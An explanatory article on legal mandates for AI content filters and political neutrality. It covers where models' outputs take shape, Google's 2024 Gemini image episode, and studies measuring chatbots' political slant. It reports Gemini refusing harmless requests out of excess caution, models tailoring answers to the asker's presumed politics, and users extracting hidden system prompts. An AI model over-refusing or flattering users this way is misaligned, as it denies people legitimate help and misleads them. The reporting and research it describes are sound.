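# Mandated content filters and neutrality requirements for AI model outputs

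## What does it mean to require or forbid a content policy in an AI model?

A content policy is a developer's set of rules for what its AI model should say, refuse or add. Every widely used chatbot and image generator has one. Many of the rules, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb, draw few complaints, but some concern race, history, elections or disputed facts. A content mandate is a government requirement that a developer adopt or avoid a particular content policy.

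Governments have begun to issue such mandates, with different aims. China requires developers to keep certain political content out of their models' answers. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems, and critics read it as an order to build in racial and gender balance. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires models sold to the US government to be free from "ideological bias". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, proposed to treat some undisclosed steering as deception. Steering means deliberately shaping a model's outputs toward an objective, by training, instructions or filtering.

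All of these assume that someone can find the content policy inside a system, change it and check the change. How well they can do this depends on where the policy is in the system.

### Where a model's outputs take shape

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its lawsuit challenging Colorado's law, contains one of the fuller public descriptions of the process. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a stake in the description because each stage at which developers exercise judgement strengthens its free-speech claim, but the engineering it describes is standard.

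**Training data.** A language model learns to predict the next fragment of text from a huge collection of examples, and developers choose the sources. Those choices can have unintended effects. OpenAI had filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for its image generators. Women appeared in a disproportionate share of the sexual images removed, and the resulting model was biased against drawing women. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), loosening the broad filters reduced that bias. A regulator outside the company sees almost nothing of this stage. It could demand a list of sources and filter settings, but it could rarely trace one answer back to them, and it could not tell from outputs alone whether developers had deliberately excluded material or the internet lacked it.

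**Fine-tuning.** A freshly trained model may ignore instructions or ramble without stopping, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on requests paired with answers they consider good. In reinforcement learning, people (or a second model trained on people's choices) rank several answers to the same request, following the developer's written guide, and the training rewards the preferred ones. In a toy example from xAI, a model associates "basketball" with the player Nikola Jokić at a strength of 0.6 and with Shai Gilgeous-Alexander at 0.3, so it names Jokić as the best player. A developer from Oklahoma City could fine-tune the model on texts that favour Gilgeous-Alexander until his figure reaches 0.9, and it would then name him instead.

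An outside regulator can see that an answer flipped but not why. It can send matched questions and compare the replies, or demand the written guide for raters, which records what the developer meant to reward but does not determine the result. In joint comments against the FTC's proposal, the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) quote research by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, according to which even a broadly representative panel of raters is likely to reproduce the prevailing norms of its society at that moment.

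**The system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that a developer or business customer gives the model before the user's message. xAI publishes Grok's, and the prompt for version 4.1 includes the line that a response "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that the evidence supports them. Where a company keeps the text secret, users sometimes extract it. The technology news site The Decoder reported that DALL·E 3 recited its hidden instructions on request, in the same words for different accounts, which suggests that the text was genuine. The system prompt is the easiest stage for a regulator to read and for a developer to rewrite. A published prompt shows what the developer asked for, but not whether the model complies.

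Some systems rewrite a user's request before the main model receives it. When a ChatGPT user asked for a picture, ChatGPT expanded the request into a detailed description and passed that to DALL·E 3. OpenAI's early testers had received images of people who were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned the rewriting to specify more varied people. This tuned rewriting is a demographic-diversity filter, which is any step that changes outputs so that groups of people appear, or receive treatment, in chosen proportions.

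This filter was unusually easy to inspect. Microsoft's documentation, *Prompt transformation*, explains that the company's cloud service returned the rewritten text with each image and that customers could not switch the rewriting off. (Microsoft retired the model in March 2026.) In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) examined the rewritten requests. "A group of rich people" became a description that opened with "a diverse group", but slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting images showed much variety. "Rich people" triggered no mention of diversity. "A successful person" produced 20 images of what looked like young white men, although none of the rewritten requests mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. Reading the rewritten requests therefore does not reveal what the image model adds from its training.

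**Retrieval of sources.** Many chatbots search the web before they answer and give the model the passages they find. On controversial questions, Grok 4.1's instructions tell it to look for sources that represent all parties and to assume that media viewpoints are biased. If a chatbot shows its citations, outsiders can count which outlets it relies on, but they can't see the pages that the search ranked too low to use.

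**Classifiers** are smaller programs that score requests or outputs and block any that pass a threshold. A misinformation classifier, for example, scores text or images on how likely they are to be false or misleading. Classifiers wrongly flag some harmless content and miss some of the content they are meant to catch. On one of OpenAI's test sets, an early classifier for sexual images wrongly flagged 22.3% of the harmless images. Better training cut that to 10.4% and barely changed the share of sexual images it caught. A regulator with access to the classifier could run this kind of test itself. With access only to the public product, it would see that some requests fail, but it might not be able to tell whether a classifier blocked them or the model refused because of its fine-tuning.

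Outside testing can therefore show that a model's outputs lean one way, but it seldom shows which stage produced the lean or whether anyone intended it. The best-known dispute over a demographic filter illustrates how much of this is left to guesswork.

### Google's Gemini images, February 2024

In early February 2024 Google let its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people, and about three weeks later it switched the feature off. The Washington Post (2024) described the post on X that did most to cause the uproar. A user had asked for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" and received four men in colonial dress, none of them white: one Native American, one Black, one Asian and one other man with darker skin. A request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Other users got racially mixed German soldiers of the Second World War. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s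 people pictures* cited the newsletter Stratechery's observation that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men.

Gemini passed image requests to a separate model, Imagen 2. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* attributed the fault to this step, in which the chatbot reinterpreted what the user had typed. Platformer also reported that Gemini rewrote requests to make the images more diverse. Some evidence for this predates the scandal. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, the AI specialist Peter Gostev had already published a way to make Gemini reveal the instructions it used for images. PhoneArena's *Google’s Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time* repeated, without confirming it, another user's claim on X that the inserted words included "South Asian" and "non-binary".

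Margaret Mitchell, who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, gave the Post another possible explanation. Google might have generated, say, ten images for each request, scored the skin tone of the people in them, and shown the four that ranked highest. Rewriting and re-ranking would look similar to users. Google declined to answer the Post's questions, so the public case for rewriting is based on extracted instructions and inference. No one outside the company knows how common the odd results were. Before the shutdown, a Post reporter asked for images of a beautiful woman, an engineer, a teacher and several other everyday subjects, and got white people.

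In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not say at what stage the tuning took place. A few days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", and promised structural changes and more testing before launches. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, printed the memo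 and judged that the error lay in the guardrails on top of the model, and that nobody at Google had intended to generate images of a female pope.

No law required any of this. Raghavan's reasons were about customers, and Colorado's governor did not sign that state's AI law until May 2024. According to the Post, companies usually add such filters after bad publicity, and the filters cost less than cleaning billions of training images. OpenAI likewise launched with only a tuned system prompt, for speed and simplicity, even though it scored 64.0 on the company's in-house test of suitably varied prompts and a setup in which another model rewrote each request scored 77.1.

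In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a crude filter reduces accuracy. They tested other models because Google had by then shut down Gemini's feature. They assembled 756 cases, each a group of participants in a historical event, and took the group's real racial or gender make-up from Wikipedia. They requested pictures of each group with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups", and used a face-recognition program to label the faces. One of their scores is the share of seven racial categories that each picture correctly includes or correctly leaves out. DALL·E 3's score fell from 64.9% on the plain request to between 56% and 57% with a diversity phrase added, or from roughly four and a half categories out of seven to four. The labels are rough, because the program assigned them from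 faces alone, but the same program scored both sets of pictures.

In June 2024, three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance, wrote to Pichai in response to the episode. They asked whether Google would commit to placing factual accuracy above "ideological viewpoints" in training its future models (U.S. Senate, 2024).

### Three kinds of mandate, and the legal routes to them

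A legislature that dislikes how Gemini behaved, or how DALL·E 3 behaved before OpenAI tuned it, can require a filter, forbid a filter, or require neutrality without specifying how developers must achieve it.

A requirement to build something is, in principle, the simplest kind to enforce, because the developer can point to the component and show its test results. It is less certain that the component does any good, as the half-effective filter that Baum and Villasenor found in DALL·E suggests.

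A ban is hard to define because the step that added "diverse" to requests for rich people also added the mansion and the evening gowns, and OpenAI used the same step to remove the names of public figures. No sensible legislator would want to ban all of these changes, so the law has to identify the forbidden ones by their purpose or their effect. Proving purpose requires internal documents or testimony, while judging effect requires a standard for what the output should have been.

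A neutrality requirement forbids a model from favouring a political or ideological side but lets the developer choose how to achieve this. The difficulty is in measuring compliance, because somebody has to define what counts as a side and decide how much favour is too much.

Laws do not always fit one heading, and lawyers disagree over which applies. The 2024 text of Colorado's act mentions no filter. It requires developers to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, but its definition of discrimination exempts the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argues that the requirement and the exemption together compel developers to build the state's view of racial justice into their models. The FTC (2026) has similarly said that the act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models. On a plainer reading, it is an anti-discrimination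 law that lets developers choose how to comply.

The legal route matters as much as the kind of order, because it determines what the government must prove and what a developer loses by refusing.

| Lever | How it reaches a content policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prohibition | A statute names an output or a design and punishes it | A law against adding race or gender terms to users' requests (hypothetical) |
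| Duty of care | The developer must take reasonable steps against a harm and chooses the steps itself | Colorado's AI Act, 2024 text |
| Purchase condition | Agencies buy only from developers who accept a content rule | Executive Order 14319 |
| Deception law | The state compares what users were led to expect with what the product does | The FTC's proposed policy statement, July 2026 |
| Disclosure duty | The developer keeps its policy but must describe it | Colorado's 2024 duty to report how a developer tests for discrimination |
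| Licensing before release | Officials review the model before the public may use it | China's review of public chatbots |
| Informal pressure | Officials write letters, hold hearings or hint at consequences, with no legal order | The senators' letter to Google, June 2024 |

Whether a rule is lawful can depend on how the government imposes it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the executive order may well be permissible for models the government buys, but they call its extension to the private market blatant viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the government treats speech differently depending on the opinion it expresses. *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think*, from the free-market R Street Institute, objects to both the order and Colorado's act but finds Colorado's more troubling, because a regulator can compel compliance while a buyer can only decline to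 buy.

### Why a ban on one policy selects another

The way models are built does not support the idea, often assumed in arguments for a ban, that a model has an original, unaltered state to which the developer could return it. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a legal critique of the FTC's proposal, describes models as design choices "all the way down". A raw model reproduces the statistical patterns of its training text, including conflicting opinions, and becomes more reliable on facts only because developers work to make it so. Leaving a tendency alone is also a policy. Models drift toward telling users what they want to hear, because users reward it, and a developer who notices the drift makes a decision about what users will read whether or not they correct it.

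Many requests also have no correct answer to return to. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King; ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. It is hard to see on what grounds a regulator would object to any of these lists.

A user might ask for a picture of a doctor without mentioning race or sex. The developer can leave the request alone, try to match the demographics of the world's population or of doctors in the user's country, or ask the user. A law that forbids added diversity terms rules out the easiest way of reaching either demographic target, and in practice it favours leaving the request alone. The user then gets the mix in the training data, which the Post describes as mostly scraped from American and European websites. Leaving that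 mix unadjusted does not make it more factual. When the Post tested the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, a request for a person receiving social services produced only non-white people, although 63% of food-stamp recipients in the United States were white.

Supporters of this argument sometimes overlook that an output can be wrong even though every model has a content policy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF themselves grant that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, and a squad of 1940s German soldiers with no white members is an error by any standard. A government could in principle penalise specific errors without pretending that a neutral original exists. The FTC is also concerned with something narrower than steering in general, namely whether a company intentionally made an output worse to serve some other objective. That distinction is real,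 but it still requires a definition of "worse", which is easy to supply for the soldiers and very hard for the doctor.

Accuracy can require more intervention, even where the facts are clear. To fix the errors that their diversity phrases had caused, Wan and colleagues had a language model look up each group's historical make-up in Wikipedia and add it to the request. DALL·E 3's score on the seven racial categories rose to about 69%, compared with 64.9% when the request had no diversity phrase. A ban on all demographic rewriting of users' requests would have prohibited the most accurate version they tested.

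## Can a model's answers be neutral, and can anyone measure it?

A neutrality requirement is enforceable only if someone can recognise a neutral answer, but people who argue about AI and politics use "neutral" in at least five ways.

### Five definitions and two questions

On the simplest definition, a neutral model does not take sides. It refuses the question or offers related information without answering it. A second definition gives every side equal space. A third gives each view space according to the evidence or expert agreement behind it, so a view with little support gets a sentence or nothing. Public opinion can also serve as the standard. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compares ChatGPT with the average American and treats the gap as a "misalignment of values".

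The last definition is even-handedness, which means answering matched requests from opposite political sides with the same depth, helpfulness and willingness. It is a property of pairs of answers, so a single answer can't show whether a model has it.

A question of fact and a question of value show how far apart these definitions are.

| Definition | "Do humans cause climate change?" | "Should the United States abolish the death penalty?" |
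|---|---|---|
| Taking no side | The model declines, or explains what a greenhouse gas is | The model declines, or lists the states that carry out executions |
| Equal space | Half the answer argues for human causes, half for natural ones | Half argues for abolition, half for keeping it |
| Weight of evidence | Yes, with the open questions about how much and how fast | Findings on deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions, with no verdict |
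| Public opinion | Mostly yes, with the doubts of a large minority of Americans | Leans toward keeping it |
| Even-handedness | Any answer can pass, if the model helps a doubter write an essay as well as it helps a believer | The same, for abolitionists and their opponents |

The public-opinion row depends on which public the model has to match. For decades, Gallup has found that most Americans support the death penalty, as The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes. A model matched to opinion in western Europe would probably lean against the death penalty.

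### When truth and balance conflict

None of the five answers about the death penalty is false, and a lawmaker could defend any of them. On climate change, however, giving both sides equal space misleads people about the state of the science, and declining to answer withholds an established fact. Matching public opinion repeats the public's mistakes in proportion to how common they are. An even-handed model will argue as well that humans aren't changing the climate as that they are, which suits a student preparing for a debate but is useless to someone who wants to know which is true.

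Requirements to be truthful and to be neutral therefore conflict where one political side rejects a well-supported claim, and a law that imposes both must specify which takes priority. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that data quality may differ between political viewpoints, so a model that pursues neutrality might have to include worse information. It also warns of "both-sidesism", in which equal presentation gives weak views undeserved credibility.

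Developers deal with this by requiring balance only on some questions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls for the model to present several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". These rules are sensible for a company, but in a statute they would only shift the dispute, because an official would have to certify that a consensus exists or that a viewpoint is legitimate. Many political questions also fall between the two columns of the table. For example, whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a matter of fact, but economists have argued over it for decades.

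A test that combines truth and balance into one score can't show when they conflict. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The combined figure doesn't show how many of the remaining failures were due to political slant rather than poor sourcing.

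Readers may also see plain facts as biased. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist whose study of slant is discussed below, told the university's business school that a model might strike people as biased just because its tone is "I'll just tell you facts." The school reported that he and his coauthors planned to test this on issues where the facts are clear.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

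Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral, for reasons of both principle and engineering. Neutrality affirms certain values, such as tolerance and civility. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are a position too. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can verify that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. On the engineering side, training data and human raters have biases. A model's outputs also vary at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a slanted answer.

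The point about moderates seems right, since a compromise can annoy both sides. The point about silence is weaker because it comes largely from cases such as wars between a strong state and a weak one, where a bystander's help would change the outcome. It is an open empirical question which side, if either, gains when a chatbot declines to recommend a candidate. Even if no perfectly neutral answer exists, an observer can often see that a model treated two sides differently, once someone has named the sides and fixed a task. Almost anyone would say a model has failed if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other.

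Fisher and colleagues accept something close to this, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, avoiding the question, presenting all reasonable views, or taking a side and labelling the bias. A developer can also give the same answer whoever asks, mirror each user's own leaning, or publish the system's known biases. The eighth is a market in which models with different slants compete.

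Each of the eight approaches has a drawback. Refusing to answer frustrates users and can keep people from learning their rights. Presenting all reasonable views produces long answers and requires someone to define "reasonable". Some approaches are also incompatible. For example, a system cannot both ignore who is asking and mirror them. If a statute required only "approximate neutrality", a developer would have to guess which approach would comply.

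Their own experiment illustrates the difficulty. They decided what kind of answer each of several groups of questions deserved, then gave the questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, all from 2024 or early 2025. On political opinions they wanted all reasonable views. GPT-4o gave them 99.3% of the time, while R1 took a side without labelling it as one in about 21% of its answers. On the rights in the United Nations' 1948 declaration they wanted a direct answer, so they counted it as a departure when Claude presented several views, which it did 68.8% of the time. But the declaration includes a right to medical care, which American politicians dispute, and a different government could have scored Claude's answers as correct. GPT-4o, which came out best, also labelled the answers. Two people checked 15 outputs from each dataset, and the agreement rate was 75%.

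So approximation is possible, but only after someone has decided which topics deserve balance. That decision is itself political.

### What the developers measured

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests five weeks apart in the autumn of 2025, using different ideas of what bias is.

OpenAI tested its models for political bias by grading answers one at a time. It wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from an angry liberal phrasing to an angry conservative one. The liberal version of a question about the border included the phrase "racist border militarization", and the conservative version included the claim that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side,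 and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on calm questions and a moderate amount on charged ones, with charged liberal questions producing more bias than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes responses on everything people use ChatGPT for, such as recipes and computer code, so the figure does not measure how often political answers are slanted. OpenAI also used its own model to grade its models against its own criteria, and it left out web search.

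To test models for political even-handedness, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching one issue from opposite political sides. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and requests for evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in a pair were equally deep, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

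A separate score measured how often a reply acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 scored highest at 46% and Grok 4 scored 34%, so a model can treat both sides equally and still seldom acknowledge opposing views. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, and Grok 4 almost never refused.

Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it reports that system prompts can appreciably change the results. The test covers mainly American politics, and each exchange consists of only one short request and one reply. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic tested its competitors' models, ranked two of them above its own, and released the requests and grading instructions for others to use.

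### What readers and reporters found

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall had people, rather than a model, judge the answers. They collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies and showed them in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning significantly left, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. Stanford GSB reported that on 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

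The three researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The models then expressed more ambivalence, readers saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. A developer can therefore lower a model's measured slant with a sentence or two of instructions.

Using human judges avoids the problem of models grading related models, but human ratings measure how slanted an answer seems. An accurate answer can still seem slanted if one party dislikes it. The study mostly avoids such cases because it concentrates on value-laden topics, so regulators cannot use it as a guide on factual ones.

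In mid-2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots contested political questions and sorted the replies by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) that the test covered about 29 issues. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time and only right-leaning ones once. DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", did so 50% of the time, and produced left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

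Four developers appear in both Anthropic's and the Post's tests.

| Developer | Matched requests treated evenly (Anthropic, November 2025) | Direct questions answered with left-leaning arguments only (Washington Post, mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
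| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The two columns cover different model versions, so no row shows a change in one model. With about 29 issues, a single answer shifts a score by more than three percentage points, and the gap between Claude and Grok in the last column may be due to one reply. Still, both tests put Google at the neutral end and OpenAI at the other, as the 10,007 readers did. Three designs with three kinds of grader would be unlikely to all produce this pattern if slant were only an artefact of the method.

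Asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only one of the six models to offer an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. This was the best of the six answers under the Post's scoring, which rewards presenting both sides, but some people would consider it the worst.

### Tests from late 2026

In October 2026 Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the coming US midterm elections. The request ended, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding" (Bot Mutiny, *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds*, 2026). *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that each model responded three times for each of 479 races, or 1,437 times in all. When they named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 answers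 (97%) and Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%). GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times.

These results are the most lopsided in the literature, but they are also fragile. When the researchers switched off web search and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Either change could be the reason. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the original question. OpenAI objected that the test used its API, through which other companies build products on its models, and so did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That objection is fair for ChatGPT, but less so for those companies' products. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) includes Parikh's report that simple prompts got the consumer apps to answer too, with largely the same choices.

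A Swedish team found a much milder slant. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, it gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues, which produced just over 148,000 texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favoured no party and usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT, the most slanted of the four developers' models in the American tests, stood out here for mostly neutral and balanced texts. Grok deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender, toward the views of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. The version was Grok 4.3, according to *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). The same version gave the Post more left-only than right-only answers but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, so an average over all topics would hide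 its slant on particular ones.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, is the closest look at ordinary use. In the last four days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states let researchers send political questions through their accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated each answer on a seven-point scale from Democratic (−3) to Republican (3). In the preliminary results, memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which is a small shift, though individual shifts could be large. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3, which recommended the Democratic candidate, with memory on. Such outright recommendations appeared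 in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

### How much of the score comes from the test

Many earlier studies gave models a political questionnaire with fixed options. Rozado, in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects that such questionnaires have calibration biases of their own and force a model to choose among answers it might never give unprompted. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that the answers also depend on the asker's apparent politics. They collected 30,990 responses from six models on three standard questionnaires, changing only what the asker revealed about themselves. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans 70% to 77% of the time. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative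 Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest this happens because models guess who is asking. When they asked the models to describe the person behind the plain questionnaire, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, and the models predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The left lean appeared in all six models on all three questionnaires, and the researchers do not conclude that it is an illusion. But they show that a questionnaire score describes how a model answers someone it presumes is an academic, and most users are not academics running surveys.

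However, *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a test that 16 leading models took dozens of times, in which reordering and rewording the questions barely changed the results. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a questionnaire can give stable but skewed results if the models make the same guess about the asker every time.

Neutrality is also hard to measure in free-form writing. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 74,000 passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each neutral passage fell between the passages for and against. They found that 88% of the variation in the neutral passages' positions was among differently worded requests to the same model in the same language on the same topic. In the remaining, systematic variation, language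 mattered about five times as much as the choice of model. The team used only one set of translations, so it could not fully separate the effect of the language from that of the particular words. Even so, testing a model once, in English, with one phrasing reveals very little about its neutrality.

**AI graders** raise a separate concern, because a grader trained on much the same text as the model it grades may share its sense of what sounds balanced. When Anthropic compared its grader with others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%. This shows that the graders are consistent, but two models with the same bias would also agree. Amayuelas and colleagues used a similar procedure to have AI judges from three developers grade the same pairs, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%.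 That spread is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's results. The judges did agree that the main problem topics were gender, immigration and climate change, and they agreed on which side was favoured. Most pairs passed, but among those that the team's main judge marked as uneven, the side arguing in favour got more help 11.5 times as often as the side arguing against, and all 11 models leaned the same way. AI graders thus seem better at finding the topics a model handles unevenly than at producing a score to use in a contract.

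Left and right also mean different things in different countries. The Post's test treated support for single-payer health care as left-leaning. In Sweden, which has had tax-funded care for decades, the same answer would hardly separate one party from another, which may partly explain why models that look left-wing in Washington look centrist in Gothenburg. Method also affects the results, even between neighbouring countries. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which popular chatbots filled in a questionnaire from Denmark's 2022 election and did tend to favour certain centrist or left-of-centre parties.

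Some slants do not fall on the left–right spectrum, so a test built around Democrats and Republicans would not detect them. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares how models analyse legally equivalent conflicts when only the countries change. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. The other models did so in at most 2.8%.

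### One model with two opposite scores

Suppose a tester picks 30 contested American issues and asks a model for two opposing essays on each. The model writes 600 words for abolishing the death penalty and 600 for keeping it, with equally good sources and equally few caveats. It does as well on the other 29 issues, so it scores 30 out of 30 on even-handedness.

The tester then asks the same model 30 direct questions, beginning with whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Each time, the model gives only the left-leaning case, so under the Post's method it is 100% one-sided.

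Both scores are correct. The essays show how the model serves people who have already picked a side, and the direct questions show what it tells people who have not. Real models have some of this character. The Swedish team found that models told to argue for or against a proposal largely did so, whatever they wrote when left to themselves. The figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in the table above point the same way, with the reservation that they concern two versions. (Anthropic's set does include some requests for the model's opinion, so it is not a pure essay test.)

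A regulator who wanted a single score would have to combine the two kinds of request, and the score would depend on the proportions. With 27 essay pairs and 3 direct questions, the model scores 90%. With 3 essay pairs and 27 direct questions, it scores 10%. The developer could also add a line to the system prompt telling the model to present both sides of any political question. If the model complied, it would pass either test, although its training would be unchanged. Whether that counts as a fix depends on whether the law regulates what users read or what the developer built.

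### What a legal test would have to specify

Hall observed in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that the Trump administration demanded AI "free from ideological bias" without giving guidance on how to define or measure such bias. A workable test would first need one of the five definitions, or a rule for which definition governs which kind of question. It would also need a list of contested questions and someone with authority to revise it. That person would have power over political speech, because moving a topic from "settled" to "contested" changes which answers are lawful.

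The law would then have to name the sides, the country whose politics define them, and the product being tested. The same model may behave differently in ChatGPT with memory on, in ChatGPT with memory off, and behind another company's customer-service page. A developer can change any of these products at any time, so a test result needs a date and a version number, and the law must say which changes require a new test.

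A test with few questions gives an imprecise measure of neutrality. If about 29 questions were a random sample of political issues, a model that scored 50% could have a true rate anywhere from roughly 32% to 68%. With Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, the margin of error around a score of 95% would be about one point at best, and somewhat larger in practice because many pairs share a topic. Testers would also need to phrase each request in several ways and repeat it several times. Developers can train their models to pass the test if the government publishes the questions, but a developer that fails a secret test cannot easily check why.

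A neutrality requirement needs a separate rule for refusals. A model that declines every political question is perfectly balanced under the first definition but fails OpenAI's test, which counts unjustified refusals as bias. If refusals count as passing, the easiest way for developers to comply is to make their models refuse all political questions.

A neutrality test can't require a perfect score. OpenAI wrote example answers to show the objectivity it wanted, and even those did not score a perfect zero on its own scale. Anthropic warns that the more dimensions a test includes, the fewer models will pass. A legislature would have to set a passing score, choose a grader, check the grader's scores against those of people from more than one party, and let developers contest their grades.

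It would also have to specify what happens when an accurate answer fails. If accuracy were a complete defence, a developer who showed that an answer was true could not be liable for its slant. This would protect the climate answer, but also a model that gives only the true facts that help one party, which OpenAI's test counts as one of the main forms of bias. The alternative is to judge the selection of facts as well as their truth, which would require an official to decide which true statements a fair answer should have included.

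## May the US government dictate by law what a private model says?

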